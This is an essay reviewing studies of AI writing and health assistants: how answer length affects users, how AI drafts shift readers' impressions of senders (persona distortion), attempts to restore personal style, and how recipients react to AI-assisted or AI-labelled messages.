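In one of the four studies in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), researchers watched 11 people read answers from two AI assistants. Participants spent an hour asking the assistants about a health concern of their own, such as osteoporosis, headaches or rib pain. One assistant was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version of it designed to ask for details that would make its answers more relevant.

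Participants often scanned the longer answers for useful parts, whereas people in an earlier study more often read whole answers. Participants also overlooked or ignored the assistant's questions. Only one of the ten directly answered a question, compared with nearly everyone in the earlier study. One participant thought the questions were rhetorical. But when asked about length, participants tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers.

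Both reactions can be genuine, because a person may like having a full answer to search through without wanting to read all of it. But people who skim may miss the assistant's questions, and an assistant that doesn't learn a person's age or medication may give less suitable advice. The sample was very small. The assistants also put their questions in inconsistent places, so length was not the only reason people missed them.

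The researchers' solution was to put the questions in the main conversation and the answer in a column beside it. When they hid the answer behind a button, some participants didn't notice that the button would open it, and all preferred to have the answer visible. In a later trial with 130 people, participants rated the redesigned assistant as more helpful than ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, but had no clear preference about which to use for a future question. The new assistant differed in both layout and behaviour, so the trial can't show what effect shorter answers would have had.

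### Can people report what they want?

If people skim answers that they say they value, their choices may be a better guide to their preferences than what they say. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) seems to support this. In the study, 50 office workers saw pairs of situations in which someone had to answer an email, and chose the one where they would rather have AI draft the reply. The situations varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine.

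Effort was the best predictor of the 750 choices, with a correlation of 0.60 across the 16 situations. Urgency had a correlation of about zero, but participants afterwards ranked it as the most important factor. Lai and colleagues then predicted people's choices from the four factors. They were right 57.7% of the time using weights based on the stated rankings, 58.9% using equal weights, and 61.3% using weights based on the choices themselves.

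What participants said and what they chose differed less than the researchers' phrase "complete preference inversion" suggests. Participants gave urgency an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, so they considered the two almost equally important. They mainly overestimated how much urgency influenced their choices. The weights based on choices also had an advantage, because they were tested on the same choices they came from. However, a model tested on choices it had not seen did nearly as well, at 60.5%.

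More importantly, the study is about when people want a draft, not how long it should be. In the PRISM data, people's specific requests for shorter or longer answers did predict how much they rewarded length in their ratings, although their relative priorities among broad qualities such as creativity and factuality did not. People may be able to report that an answer was too long even if they are poor at ranking abstract reasons.

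Users' statements and ratings don't show whether longer answers leave them better off, and none of the studies above varied length while keeping the content the same. Researchers could give people the same answer with and without filler, like the pairs Kim and colleagues made to test reward models, then measure satisfaction immediately, test what people understood, and check a month later whether they were still using the assistant. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomised trials of length, and Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the features of answers to similar prompts.

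### When people favour shorter answers

The preference for length depends on the task. In PRISM, it was weakest in open conversations, where people could talk about anything they liked. An extra standard deviation of length added 1.68 points more to the score in conversations about controversial topics than in open ones, and 0.96 points more in conversations about values. The effect was also larger when the prompt was long. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the same increase in length would still add about three points in an open conversation with a short prompt, so people there still preferred longer answers, but less strongly.

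Brevity is an obvious fit for questions with a one-word answer, but YapBench measures excess characters, not how users feel about them. Brevity may also suit looking things up. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena stopped adjusting its search rankings for style in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. The log does not give the direction of the difference.

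A short response can also be better when the assistant needs more information. In the first study by Sayres and colleagues, eight of ten people preferred an assistant that asked questions for several turns before explaining their symptoms. Some compared it to talking to a doctor. People with simpler needs may feel differently. In the second study, some participants preferred ordinary Gemini because its answers were comprehensive and they didn't need to narrow down the question.

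Chen and colleagues also estimated how much the weight people give to length varies between individuals. If those weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would generally rate shorter answers higher. This figure is rough because it depends on the statistical model, and a method with fewer assumptions could not confirm that the differences were stable. People who considered it especially important for an AI to reflect their values rewarded length less, which the researchers had not expected.

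The weight participants gave to length varied as much between one person's conversations as between people. Allowing for both kinds of variation, shorter answers would have the advantage in about one conversation in six. Those conversations are difficult to identify in advance. A general model correctly predicted which of two answers a participant would rate higher 65.8% of the time, and adding that person's comments from other conversations about length and other specific features improved its accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points.

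## How does an assistant's draft change the way its sender is seen, and do senders mind?

When a user sends a draft under their own name, the recipient judges the user by it. An assistant can make the user seem better informed or more certain than they are without adding a false statement.

*Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence on this question. The paper defines *persona distortion* as a systematic difference between how readers see a person who writes with AI and how they see the same person writing alone. In its experiments, AI drafts made users seem better informed, more cheerful and more extreme in their opinions. Users disliked the idea of some of these changes, but most still preferred the AI's version to their own.

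### Two paragraphs from each user

The main study took place in June and July 2025. Each of 1,501 British adults considered three political propositions, such as "The UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccinations for all eligible citizens." They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

An AI model (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT) then wrote a paragraph on the same proposition. The researchers gave the model only the user's rating, only their reasons or only their paragraph. They told it to write 100 to 150 words, or to match the length of the user's paragraph if it had one. Extra length is therefore unlikely to explain much of the result.

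Users edited the AI's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. They then chose which of the two they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone, or said they liked both equally.

A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing who wrote them or that AI was involved. The 29 questions covered the quality of the writing and the writer's apparent opinions, personality, emotions and background. For the main comparison, the researchers used the AI paragraphs as edited and left out the 16% of cases in which users preferred their own version, because those users would probably not have sent the AI's. The results were similar with those cases included.

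### How readers saw the users

The table shows how much readers' average ratings changed when they read the AI-assisted paragraph instead of the user's own.

| Impression | Change on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Informative | +22.7 |
| Optimistic | +9.5 |
| Clear | +9.0 |
| Hopeful | +8.9 |
| Relevant | +8.3 |
| Confident | +7.4 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.3 |
| Excited | +4.1 |
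| Fearful | −0.6 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.7 |
| Disgusted | −3.1 |
| Angry | −3.2 |

Most of these shifts are modest for any one paragraph. Confidence ratings, for example, rose by 7.4 points, about a third of the standard deviation (24.1 points) among paragraphs people wrote themselves. Ratings of how informative the text seemed rose much more. Some of that increase probably came from arguments the model supplied, especially when it was given only a number. A rating of 80 for compulsory vaccination doesn't show whether the user is worried about hospital beds or about a sick relative.

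The drafts changed readers' impressions roughly half as much when the user had written a full paragraph first. Across the 20 impressions rated from 0 to 100, the average shift was 10.2 points when the model was given only the rating and 9.8 when it was given the reasons. With the user's full paragraph, the shift was 5.9 points when the model was told to "improve" it and 4.5 when told to "rewrite" it. The three models barely differed, with average shifts of 8.3 or 8.4 points.

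Readers also guessed at the users' backgrounds. With an AI-assisted paragraph, the odds that readers would place the user in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as high, the odds for a higher income bracket were 4.4 times as high, and the odds of seeming to be a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high. If readers would have taken 80 in 100 users for native speakers from their own writing, they would take about 94 for native speakers from the AI-assisted paragraphs. The odds of seeming White rose only slightly, by a factor of 1.1.

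Users also seemed more alike, with readers' impressions of them varying less on 22 of the 29 questions. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found a similar narrowing in the writing itself. When models polished or rewrote texts, the content mostly survived, but the texts varied 21–50% less in complexity.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of users with the users' answers to the same questions about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a press summary of the work by Sourati and colleagues, reports that in research on personality tests, people's traits were harder to infer correctly from their writing after a model had edited it. People's own writing can misrepresent them too, so someone who knows a lot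 about immigration law but writes awkwardly might still come across more accurately with an assistant's help.

### Calmer in tone, stronger in opinion

The AI-assisted paragraphs expressed a narrower and more agreeable range of feeling, yet the opinions in them seemed stronger. These effects are compatible because an opinion can become firmer without becoming angrier. In an invented example, a user writes, "I suppose I'm mostly for it, though my sister had a bad reaction to hers," and the assistant changes this to "Mandatory vaccination is a necessary step to protect public health." The new sentence is polite, but it omits the user's doubt and the sister's reaction.

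In the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, by contrast, people who relied heavily on a chatbot were more likely to write essays that took no side. The results probably differ because the model in the British study always received the user's rating, reasons or paragraph, which gave it a position to argue. In the essay trial, a user could ask for an essay on money and happiness without saying what they thought.

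The results on emotion also seem to conflict. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models increased the density of both positive and negative words in student essays, whereas British readers saw more hope but less anger, disgust and fear. The subject matter may partly explain the difference. A model developing the safety argument in an essay about self-driving cars can add negative words such as "crash" and "risk". People writing about politics are more likely to be angry to begin with, so their drafts contain anger that a model can remove.

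The two studies also measured different things. Abdulhai and colleagues counted emotional words from a list, while Röttger and colleagues asked readers what the writer seemed to feel. Suppose a user writes, "They've done it to us again, and not one of them will pick up the phone." The sentence sounds furious but contains few words that would be on such a list. An assistant might turn it into "This decision risks serious harm to vulnerable families and undermines public trust." That version has several emotional words but sounds formal and impersonal.

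Much of the feeling in the writer's first version comes from its informal, personal voice, which models tend to remove. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) finds that when models rewrite personal stories, they use fewer contractions and less first person. In one example, a school-leaver's distraught account of a break-up begins "We'd been friends since year 9". GPT-5.4, asked only to improve the text, changed this to "We had been friends since Year 9". This small change makes the writer sound more composed, though the facts are the same.

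A third measure of emotion is polarity, the balance between positive and negative language. *CLEAR* (2025) applies this to arguments that Llama 3.1 had rewritten and finds a slight move towards neutral, with average polarity falling from 13.2% to 11.4%. This result doesn't contradict the word counts either, because a text that gains positive and negative words in equal measure can keep the same polarity. Of the three measures, readers' ratings are the most direct evidence of how a sender comes across.

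### What users accepted

Users preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. They had already written their own version, so choosing the AI's did not save them any work. In just over half of those cases, they said the AI's paragraph reflected their opinion better than their own did.

Users edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of the edits were small. The median similarity before and after editing was 0.96, where 1 means identical text. People writing a job application or a letter to a councillor might edit more carefully than these paid participants, whose paragraphs would go to strangers.

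The researchers also asked users how far they agreed, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), that it would be acceptable for an assistant to distort their writing in various ways. Average agreement was 81 for making it seem clearer, 73 for more informative and 72 for more relevant, but only 35 for more politically extreme. Users generally disliked the idea of an assistant changing how readers saw their opinions, emotions or background, though they passed along paragraphs that did all three.

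Users tended to find larger changes more acceptable (correlation 0.67). Someone choosing between two whole paragraphs may accept a small, unwelcome change in how extreme they seem for the sake of a large gain in clarity, so their choice doesn't show that they approve of every difference.

### Warnings

Users may also have accepted the paragraphs because they didn't know an assistant could change how they came across. Röttger and colleagues tested this with 669 new users, some of whom saw a warning before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. The warning covered unwelcome changes (such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme"), welcome changes, or both.

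Without a warning, users edited 23% of the paragraphs and preferred the AI's version 58% of the time. None of the warnings changed either figure significantly. Each group had only about 160 users, so the experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points.

The experiment makes it unlikely that users prefer AI writing because they don't know its general risks, but they may still have been unable to spot the problem in their own text. The warnings described what AI tends to do and did not point to anything in the paragraph on the screen. A user could believe the warning, reread the paragraph, find nothing extreme and assume that this one was fine. The researchers' conclusion that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference is therefore too broad.

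### Asking the model to preserve the user's opinion

If users don't correct the drafts, developers could try to make them more faithful. In another experiment, with 769 users and 2,543 readers, the researchers tried to stop models from making opinions seem more extreme. The models worked from the users' listed reasons, because the effect had been strongest when they did. Without any correction, the AI paragraphs made users seem 7.4 points more extreme.

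The simpler remedy was to add 113 words to the prompt, saying that AI assistance makes opinions seem more extreme, that most users dislike this, and that the model should not distort the user's position. The effect fell by about a sixth, to 6.2 points. This reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so the prompt may have helped slightly or not at all. Similarly, Mehrotra (2026), in *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions*, reports that AI tools nudged social media posts towards one side of a debate even when told to preserve the meaning.

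For the second remedy, *reranking*, the researchers had the model write ten candidate paragraphs and automatically selected the most faithful one. They trained two reward models on the ratings from the main study. One predicted where readers would place a candidate paragraph on a scale from 0 (against the proposition) to 100 (in favour). The other used the user's reasons to predict where readers would have placed the user's own paragraph.

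The system then compared how far each prediction was from the neutral midpoint of 50:

> difference = |candidate − 50| − |user's own − 50|

It multiplied the size of each candidate's difference from the user by 0.688 if the candidate was more extreme and by 0.448 if it was more moderate, then chose the candidate with the smallest result. The weights reflect how many users objected to each kind of change.

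Suppose the system predicts that readers would place the user's own paragraph at 70, which is 20 points from the midpoint. Of three candidates, the one predicted at 82 is 12 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 8.3, the one at 74 is 4 points too extreme and gets 2.8, and the one at 66 is 4 points too moderate and gets 1.8. The user receives the one at 66 because it has the lowest penalty. The formula uses only distance from the midpoint, so a candidate at 30 would get no penalty despite being on the opposite side. That is unlikely to matter much when the model is working from the user's own reasons, but it would be a serious flaw in a tool that had less input from the user.

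Reranking cut the distortion from 7.4 points to 3.4. But users preferred the AI's paragraph to their own only 49% of the time, compared with 59% without correction. Reranking also shrank the gains in some qualities that users liked, by 27% for apparent confidence and clarity and by 17% for apparent knowledge.

The more extreme a writer seemed, the more confident (correlation 0.60) and clear (0.52) they usually seemed. Reranking had the largest effect on the impressions most closely linked to extremity, reducing them more than the others. Röttger and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to remove the distortions users dislike without removing some they value, which gives developers little commercial reason to try.

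The link is probably real, but the experiment may overstate how much choosing text by predicted opinion lowers acceptance. With reranking, the model wrote ten candidates instead of one paragraph, and the system then chose among them by predicted opinion. The experiment did not test picking one of the ten at random, so some of the fall in acceptance could come from the way the model produced the candidates. A system could also look for a candidate that scores well on both clarity and faithfulness.

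### Trust and persuasion

The changes in readers' impressions also came with changes in their behavior. The researchers had 802 new readers play a game with real money in June 2026. Each reader received 20 pence per round and decided how much to give to the author of a paragraph. The researchers told readers that the gift would triple and that the author could then return some of it, so readers could gain by giving to a trustworthy author.

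Readers gave an average of 1.56 pence more to people who wrote their paragraphs with AI assistance than to people who wrote without it. The advantage was 0.58 pence when the AI had changed readers' impressions only a little, and 2.49 pence when it had changed them a lot.

A further experiment measured persuasion by having 7,996 readers rate their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than unassisted ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. Here too, the advantage was larger (2.87 points) when the AI had changed impressions a lot, and not significant when it had changed them little.

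These are benefits for a user who wants to win an argument, but they also suggest that polish can lead readers to trust a draft more than its content warrants. However, the researchers' measure of distortion averaged changes in all 20 ratings made on a numerical scale, including clarity and relevance. A muddled paragraph that became clear would count as highly distorted, and readers have good reason to find a clear argument more persuasive. The experiments don't separate the effect of greater clarity from the effect of making the author seem more knowledgeable than they are. Readers also didn't know AI was involved, and a recipient who suspects it may react quite differently.

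### Editing a draft back into one's own style

Most users in these studies barely edited the political paragraphs, which were written for strangers. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people can restore their own style in personal writing when they try. Participants chose from tasks such as wedding vows, apologies, eulogies and letters of condolence. They wrote two texts alone. For each of four others, they listed some details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves. The analysis covers 81 people and excludes anyone who never edited a draft.

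To measure style, the researchers used a program that gives similar embeddings to texts by the same author. When tested on the unassisted texts, the program picked out another text by the same person from 81 candidates 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing. It therefore detects personal style, though far from perfectly.

On tasks where participants considered personal style most important, editing the AI's draft raised its similarity to their own unassisted writing from about 0.51 to 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match, and lowered its similarity to other AI-written text from 0.73 to 0.69. The edited drafts were still closer to the model's style than to the participant's, though editing had narrowed the gap by about two-fifths. They also resembled other participants' edited drafts more than they resembled the participant's own unassisted writing.

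The edits varied. Participants used five times as many contractions as the model had. They adopted British spellings, added religious language to eulogies, and corrected facts in about 31% of the drafts. One person cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". But another added "She will forever be a part of our lives", so not everyone regards stock sentiments as foreign to them.

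Much of the model's style remained after participants edited the drafts. They removed only 23% of the 254 em dashes and seldom changed words such as "exploring" and "guiding", which were much more common in the AI's text than in their own. In one letter, a participant apologising to a friend for shouting in an Italian restaurant added that it had caused "a bit of a scene". This was one of the more successful edited letters and was much closer to the participant's own style, but it still contained the model's sentence "Our friendship means the world to me".

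Participants rated the AI drafts they had edited as just as representative of their personal style as the texts they had written alone. They found editing somewhat less demanding than writing from scratch, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit an AI draft in future when personal style mattered. Twenty would rather write alone, and three would use the AI's draft without editing it. Those who preferred to write alone were more likely to complain that the drafts were unoriginal than that fixing the style took too much effort.

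The program may have been wrong and the participants right. Participants' ratings of how much a text sounded like them correlated only weakly with the program's scores (0.24). The program also picks up habits that people may not consider part of their style. When one participant added two sentences with the typo "anotjer" and no spaces after the commas, the draft's similarity to their own writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80. With those errors corrected, it was 0.70.

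The comparison was also imperfect because each person's style had to be judged from two short texts written for different tasks. Someone may write wedding vows differently from a thank-you letter, and the program would then underestimate how well they had edited the vows. Baumler and colleagues also did not ask recipients for their views. A sister or an old friend knows how the sender normally writes and might notice what the sender missed.

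### A trade-off or an unnoticed change?

There are two main explanations for why users accept drafts that change how they come across. They may notice that the draft has lost some of their voice and accept this in return for clearer writing, or they may not notice the change.

Some users clearly notice that AI-assisted text sounds less like them. The heavy chatbot users in the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues were satisfied with their essays but said they were less in their own voice. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), some respondents disowned AI-assisted text because "it sounded nothing like me", while some who had personalised their tools still felt that the writing was theirs. The reranking experiment also fits a trade-off, since users liked the AI's paragraphs less when these lost some clarity and confidence.

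Other results are harder to explain as users knowingly giving up accuracy for polish. In about half the cases where users preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, they said it was because the AI's reflected their opinion better. In the study by Baumler and colleagues, participants who were trying to restore their style believed they had fully succeeded. Good prose may also discourage people from looking closely. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that researchers editing scientific abstracts without knowing their source considered the AI-written ones closer to ready for submission and intended to change them less.

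Users might also come to agree with the draft. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes growing experimental evidence that writing with AI can change both the opinions people express and the ones they hold afterwards. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* covers two such experiments, in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays, some with suggestions from an AI that the researchers had biased towards one side. A person whose view shifted while reading a draft can honestly say that the draft reflects their opinion, even if they thought differently before reading it.

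Why users accept a draft that changes how they come across probably depends on what it changes. They can compare its wording with the way they normally write, so many who accept a loss of voice probably do so knowingly. They will find it much harder to judge how extreme or well educated a stranger will think they are. They may read a firm sentence with their own doubts in mind, while the recipient has only the sentence. Users more likely accept changes to those impressions because they don't notice them.

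Showing users how readers had rated their own paragraph and the AI's version before they chose between them would be a better test than a general warning. If someone learned that readers found the AI's version 20 points clearer but 10 points more extreme, and still chose it, that would be good evidence of a deliberate trade-off. If many users switched to their own version or began editing the AI's, that would suggest they hadn't noticed the difference when they first chose.

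## How do recipients react to assisted messages?

The readers who rated the political paragraphs would never meet the writers, but most messages go to someone who has to answer, pay, forgive or work with the sender. An assistant can change how that person reacts in several ways, some favorable to the sender and some not.

An assisted message can affect recipients through its *tone*, their *beliefs* about who wrote it, and its *reading time*. Sam, for example, received the 116-word apology for a late report. The note's warmth might make Sam like the sender more, even if Sam knows nothing about AI. Sam might also decide that a machine wrote the apology and think less of the sender, which could happen even if the sender had typed every word. Whoever Sam thinks wrote it, the note takes about half a minute to read, though the news would fit in one sentence.

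Simply comparing assisted and unassisted messages mixes together the effects of tone, reading time, and recipients' beliefs about whether AI was used. To isolate tone, researchers show recipients different wordings and don't mention AI. To isolate belief, they put different labels on the same text. There are good experiments of both kinds, but much less evidence about reading time.

### Tone in a negotiation

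In *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone*, Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg (2026) studied both sides of a negotiation. In two experiments in early 2023, 1,532 people in the UK imagined haggling over a bicycle repair with the only suitable shop in the area. Each wrote one sentence telling the shop how they felt about its offers so far.

An assistant then recommended a change of tone. It was a small program, not a chatbot, that classified the sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and users did any rewriting themselves. If the sentence was positive, the assistant advised the user to sound "assertive" to get a better offer, and if it was negative, to sound "friendly" to make a good impression. Neutral sentences could get either recommendation. About half the users instead received one of the two at random, whatever they had written.

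In the first experiment, 46% of users revised their sentence, and in the second, 49% did. Revision rates were 57% and 58% when the advice depended on what users had written, and 36% and 40% when it was random. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, users did not prefer advice to be friendlier. In the second experiment, they revised more often when told to be assertive (53%) than when told to be friendlier (45%). The first experiment found no significant difference.

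In a third experiment, 408 other people played the role of the shop. They rated original and revised sentences on nine-point scales and were not told that an assistant was involved. The table gives the average ratings for sentences revised after the tailored advice.

| Advice to the user | What recipients rated | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound friendly | Positive tone | 3.82 | 4.66 |
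| Sound friendly | Would enjoy working with this customer | 3.77 | 4.62 |
| Sound assertive | Negative tone | 3.73 | 4.17 |
| Sound assertive | Would make concessions | 5.20 | 4.71 |

Hagedorn and colleagues found that friendlier sentences made a better impression on recipients. Assertive sentences made recipients less willing to concede, although the assistant had told users to expect the opposite. Willingness to concede fell further, from 5.16 to 4.19, after random advice to be assertive. Earlier research had found that anger can win concessions. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest that their recipients had no real deal to lose, so they may have reacted to the unpleasantness and ignored the implied threat.

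The experiment shows that users can change how a recipient feels, for better or worse, by following an assistant's advice about tone. But it isn't evidence that more warmth is always better, because the original messages were single sentences that recipients found rather cool. Making one of those friendlier is very different from adding "you are an absolutely amazing colleague" to a note that was already polite.

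### Suggested replies in live chat

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports two earlier experiments that used real conversations to study *smart replies*, the one-tap responses that messaging programs suggest. In the first experiment, 219 pairs of people discussed a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. The researchers randomly chose who would see Google's suggestions, and participants didn't know whether their partner had them.

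Smart replies made up about 14% of the messages sent. Access was random and hidden, so the researchers could use it to estimate the effect of a partner actually using the suggestions. More use by a partner led people to rate that partner as more cooperative, feel closer to them, and write more positive messages themselves.

By contrast, the more people *thought* their partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative and more domineering they considered that partner, even after the researchers adjusted for actual use. People were poor at guessing, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use. The association doesn't prove that suspicion caused the dislike, since someone who found a partner cold might have attributed the coldness to smart replies.

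In the second experiment, each of 291 pairs received either Google's suggestions, only positive suggestions, only negative ones, or none. Conversations with the negative suggestions were less positive than those with the positive suggestions or Google's. But Google's suggestions did not make conversations significantly more positive than having none. The differences almost disappeared when the researchers excluded the suggested messages, so the suggestions had little effect on what people typed themselves. The evidence that smart replies make conversations more positive is therefore mixed.

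There seems to be no direct replication with a modern chatbot. The nearest later test is *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments with 1,637 people. Participants played the same kind of money game as in Röttger and colleagues' study, except that writers used their message to try to persuade the other player to send points. For half the writers, a language model suggested how to continue their text.

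The assisted messages were longer and more positive in tone, and scored slightly lower on a measure of authentic language. None of this made much difference to trust. In the second experiment, people who wrote alone received slightly more points, but recipients' stated trust was the same. Assistance mainly benefited the writers, who earned about as much trust in less time.

The improvement in ratings that Hohenstein and colleagues found did not reappear when the task was a single message asking a stranger for money. Recipients have good reason to discount friendly words from someone who gains from being believed. Writers in Röttger and colleagues' game gained slightly from using AI, but they wrote about politics and did not ask for anything.

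### The same message with a different label

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a friend, feedback from a colleague, or an application for a job as a nanny or a data analyst. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, each about 230 words long.

Some participants read that Alex had written the email "word by word", and others that Alex had generated all of it with a chatbot and changed nothing. A third group read that either was possible, and a fourth read nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The researchers combined the ratings into a score whose units are roughly standard deviations.

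| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

Participants judged Alex far less favourably when they knew that Alex had used AI. One participant, told that a chatbot had written the thank-you note, said they would have been "very upset and hurt". But participants who were told nothing about AI judged Alex as favourably as those who believed that Alex had written every word.

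The scores also give an estimate of how suspicious people were when the researchers raised the possibility. If an unsure recipient averages the two impressions according to how likely each author seems, then:

> impression when unsure = chance of human × impression if human + chance of AI × impression if AI

Solving this with the scores in the table gives about a 19% chance that a chatbot wrote the email. Yet 46% of the participants had used a chatbot for a message to someone else in the previous two weeks. Molnar reports, in an article excerpted by the University of Michigan, that research with more than 1,300 people gave the same result. Frequent AI users penalised AI use slightly less when they knew about it, but they were no more suspicious when nobody mentioned it.

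These results suggest that a typical chatbot style did not reveal that senders had used AI, at least in November 2024, when the first experiment took place. People may have become more alert to stock phrases since then. More importantly, Alex was imaginary, so participants did not know how Alex normally wrote. A colleague who has received two-line emails from someone for three years could notice much more easily when that person sends four paragraphs with an inspirational closing.

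### Why thanks and apologies suffer most

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labelling a message as AI-assisted makes recipients think badly of the sender or just makes the message weaker evidence about the sender. In the main experiment, 280 people read a message from a friend, John, after a community event they had organised together. In it, John thanked them, apologised, boasted or blamed them. Half the participants also saw a note that John had written parts of the message with the help of AI. All participants rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

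| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label lowered John's rating by about a point when he was nice. When he was unpleasant, the label made no significant difference, and if anything he seemed slightly warmer. A general dislike of AI users would have lowered all four ratings.

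A smaller experiment directly measured how strongly a message suggests that its sender is warm or cold. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person, and then a cold person, would be to write the message. The researchers divided the rating for a warm person by the sum of the two, so ratings of 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one give 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. A result above 0.5 suggests a warm sender, a result below 0.5 suggests a cold one, and 0.5 suggests neither. Apologies averaged 0.75 when unlabelled and 0.50 when labelled. Messages of blame averaged 0.39 when unlabelled and 0.50 when labelled, but this smaller difference was not statistically significant.

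The label therefore cancelled the apology's effect on how participants judged John's character. Participants rarely took his use of AI as a sign of malice. When asked why he had used it, they most often guessed that he needed help finding the words. But they rated him less competent, with an average of 4.09 compared with 4.70.

This helps explain why effusive drafts are risky. A user who accepts extra warmth from an assistant benefits only while the recipient believes the warmth is the user's own. If the recipient finds out it isn't, the warmest sentences lose the most value.

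The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies with nearly 4,000 British participants. Participants judged people more negatively for using AI across many tasks, and most of all for love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar result for condolences.

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 people in Japan rate the author of a text before and after being told how much of it AI had supposedly written or edited. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability generally fell, most sharply for social and personal writing. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant. Rating the same author twice may have exaggerated the drop, because participants could tell what change the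 researchers were studying.

Users seem to sense the difference too. In Fu and colleagues' diary study, they rated their experience 7.6 out of 10 on average when writing to a professional contact and 6.3 when writing to someone close.

The penalty for AI authorship may also apply to messages written by human strangers. In *The illusion of empathy*, a study of emotional messages, authenticity ratings fell from 3.78 to 2.08 when participants learned that AI had written the text. They fell almost as far, from 3.80 to 2.15, when the author was an unknown person, and rose from 3.83 to 4.35 when it was a friend. People seem to value a comforting message partly because a particular person took the trouble to write it, so they would presumably be about as disappointed to learn that a ghostwriter had written it.

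### Managers' emails

At work, recipients may care less about intimacy but still want to know whether praise is sincere. Cardon and Coman (2025), in *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing*, surveyed 1,100 American professionals about this. According to HR Reporter's *Using AI for internal communications?*, participants saw an AI-generated congratulatory email from a supervisor who had used low, medium or high AI assistance.

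HR Dive reports that more than 80% of employees considered a supervisor sincere when AI assistance was low, but only 40–52% did when it was high. Employees still tended to find AI-assisted messages professional, so an email could seem well written and still hurt a manager's credibility. Employees also accepted AI for routine information such as meeting reminders.

Survey respondents reacted to a supervisor the researchers described. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* warns that regular AI use can undermine trust between managers and employees, but a reaction to a single email can't show how trust develops over months. Employees who already know that their manager means well may not care whether the manager or an AI chose the words.

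### When a label makes no difference

Telling people that AI helped write a message does not always worsen their reaction to it. Diamond (2024), in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*, gave 26 people 18 short messages on subjects such as films, gossip and plans to meet. Each message was randomly shown with a note that AI had helped, a note that it hadn't, or no note. Participants rated the tone, the clarity and how well the writer had conveyed the intended meaning, each from 0 to 10. The labels had no statistically significant effect on the ratings.

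The title is too strong for such a small sample. Messages labelled as AI-assisted scored 0.06 points lower for tone, 0.33 lower for clarity and 0.29 lower for conveying intent than those labelled as unassisted. The margins of error include both a drop of about 0.8 points in clarity and a slight gain. Most participants were university students, largely in science and engineering, and Diamond acknowledges that they may have been unusually comfortable with AI.

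Even with a larger sample, this design might have missed the harm that other studies found, because its questions were about the message and not the sender. Learning that the sender had help doesn't make a message less clear. Khadpe and colleagues describe research in which arguments labelled as AI-generated were as persuasive as those labelled as human, although people trusted the AI source less.

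The purpose of the message also matters, because an apology needs to show that the sender cares and a request for a film recommendation doesn't. This may also be why Purcell and colleagues found that telling recipients about AI had no meaningful effect on trust. Their players were strangers making a single transaction for money, so the message would not have been strong evidence of affection anyway. Their null result is the more convincing one because the sample was much larger and recipients risked real money.

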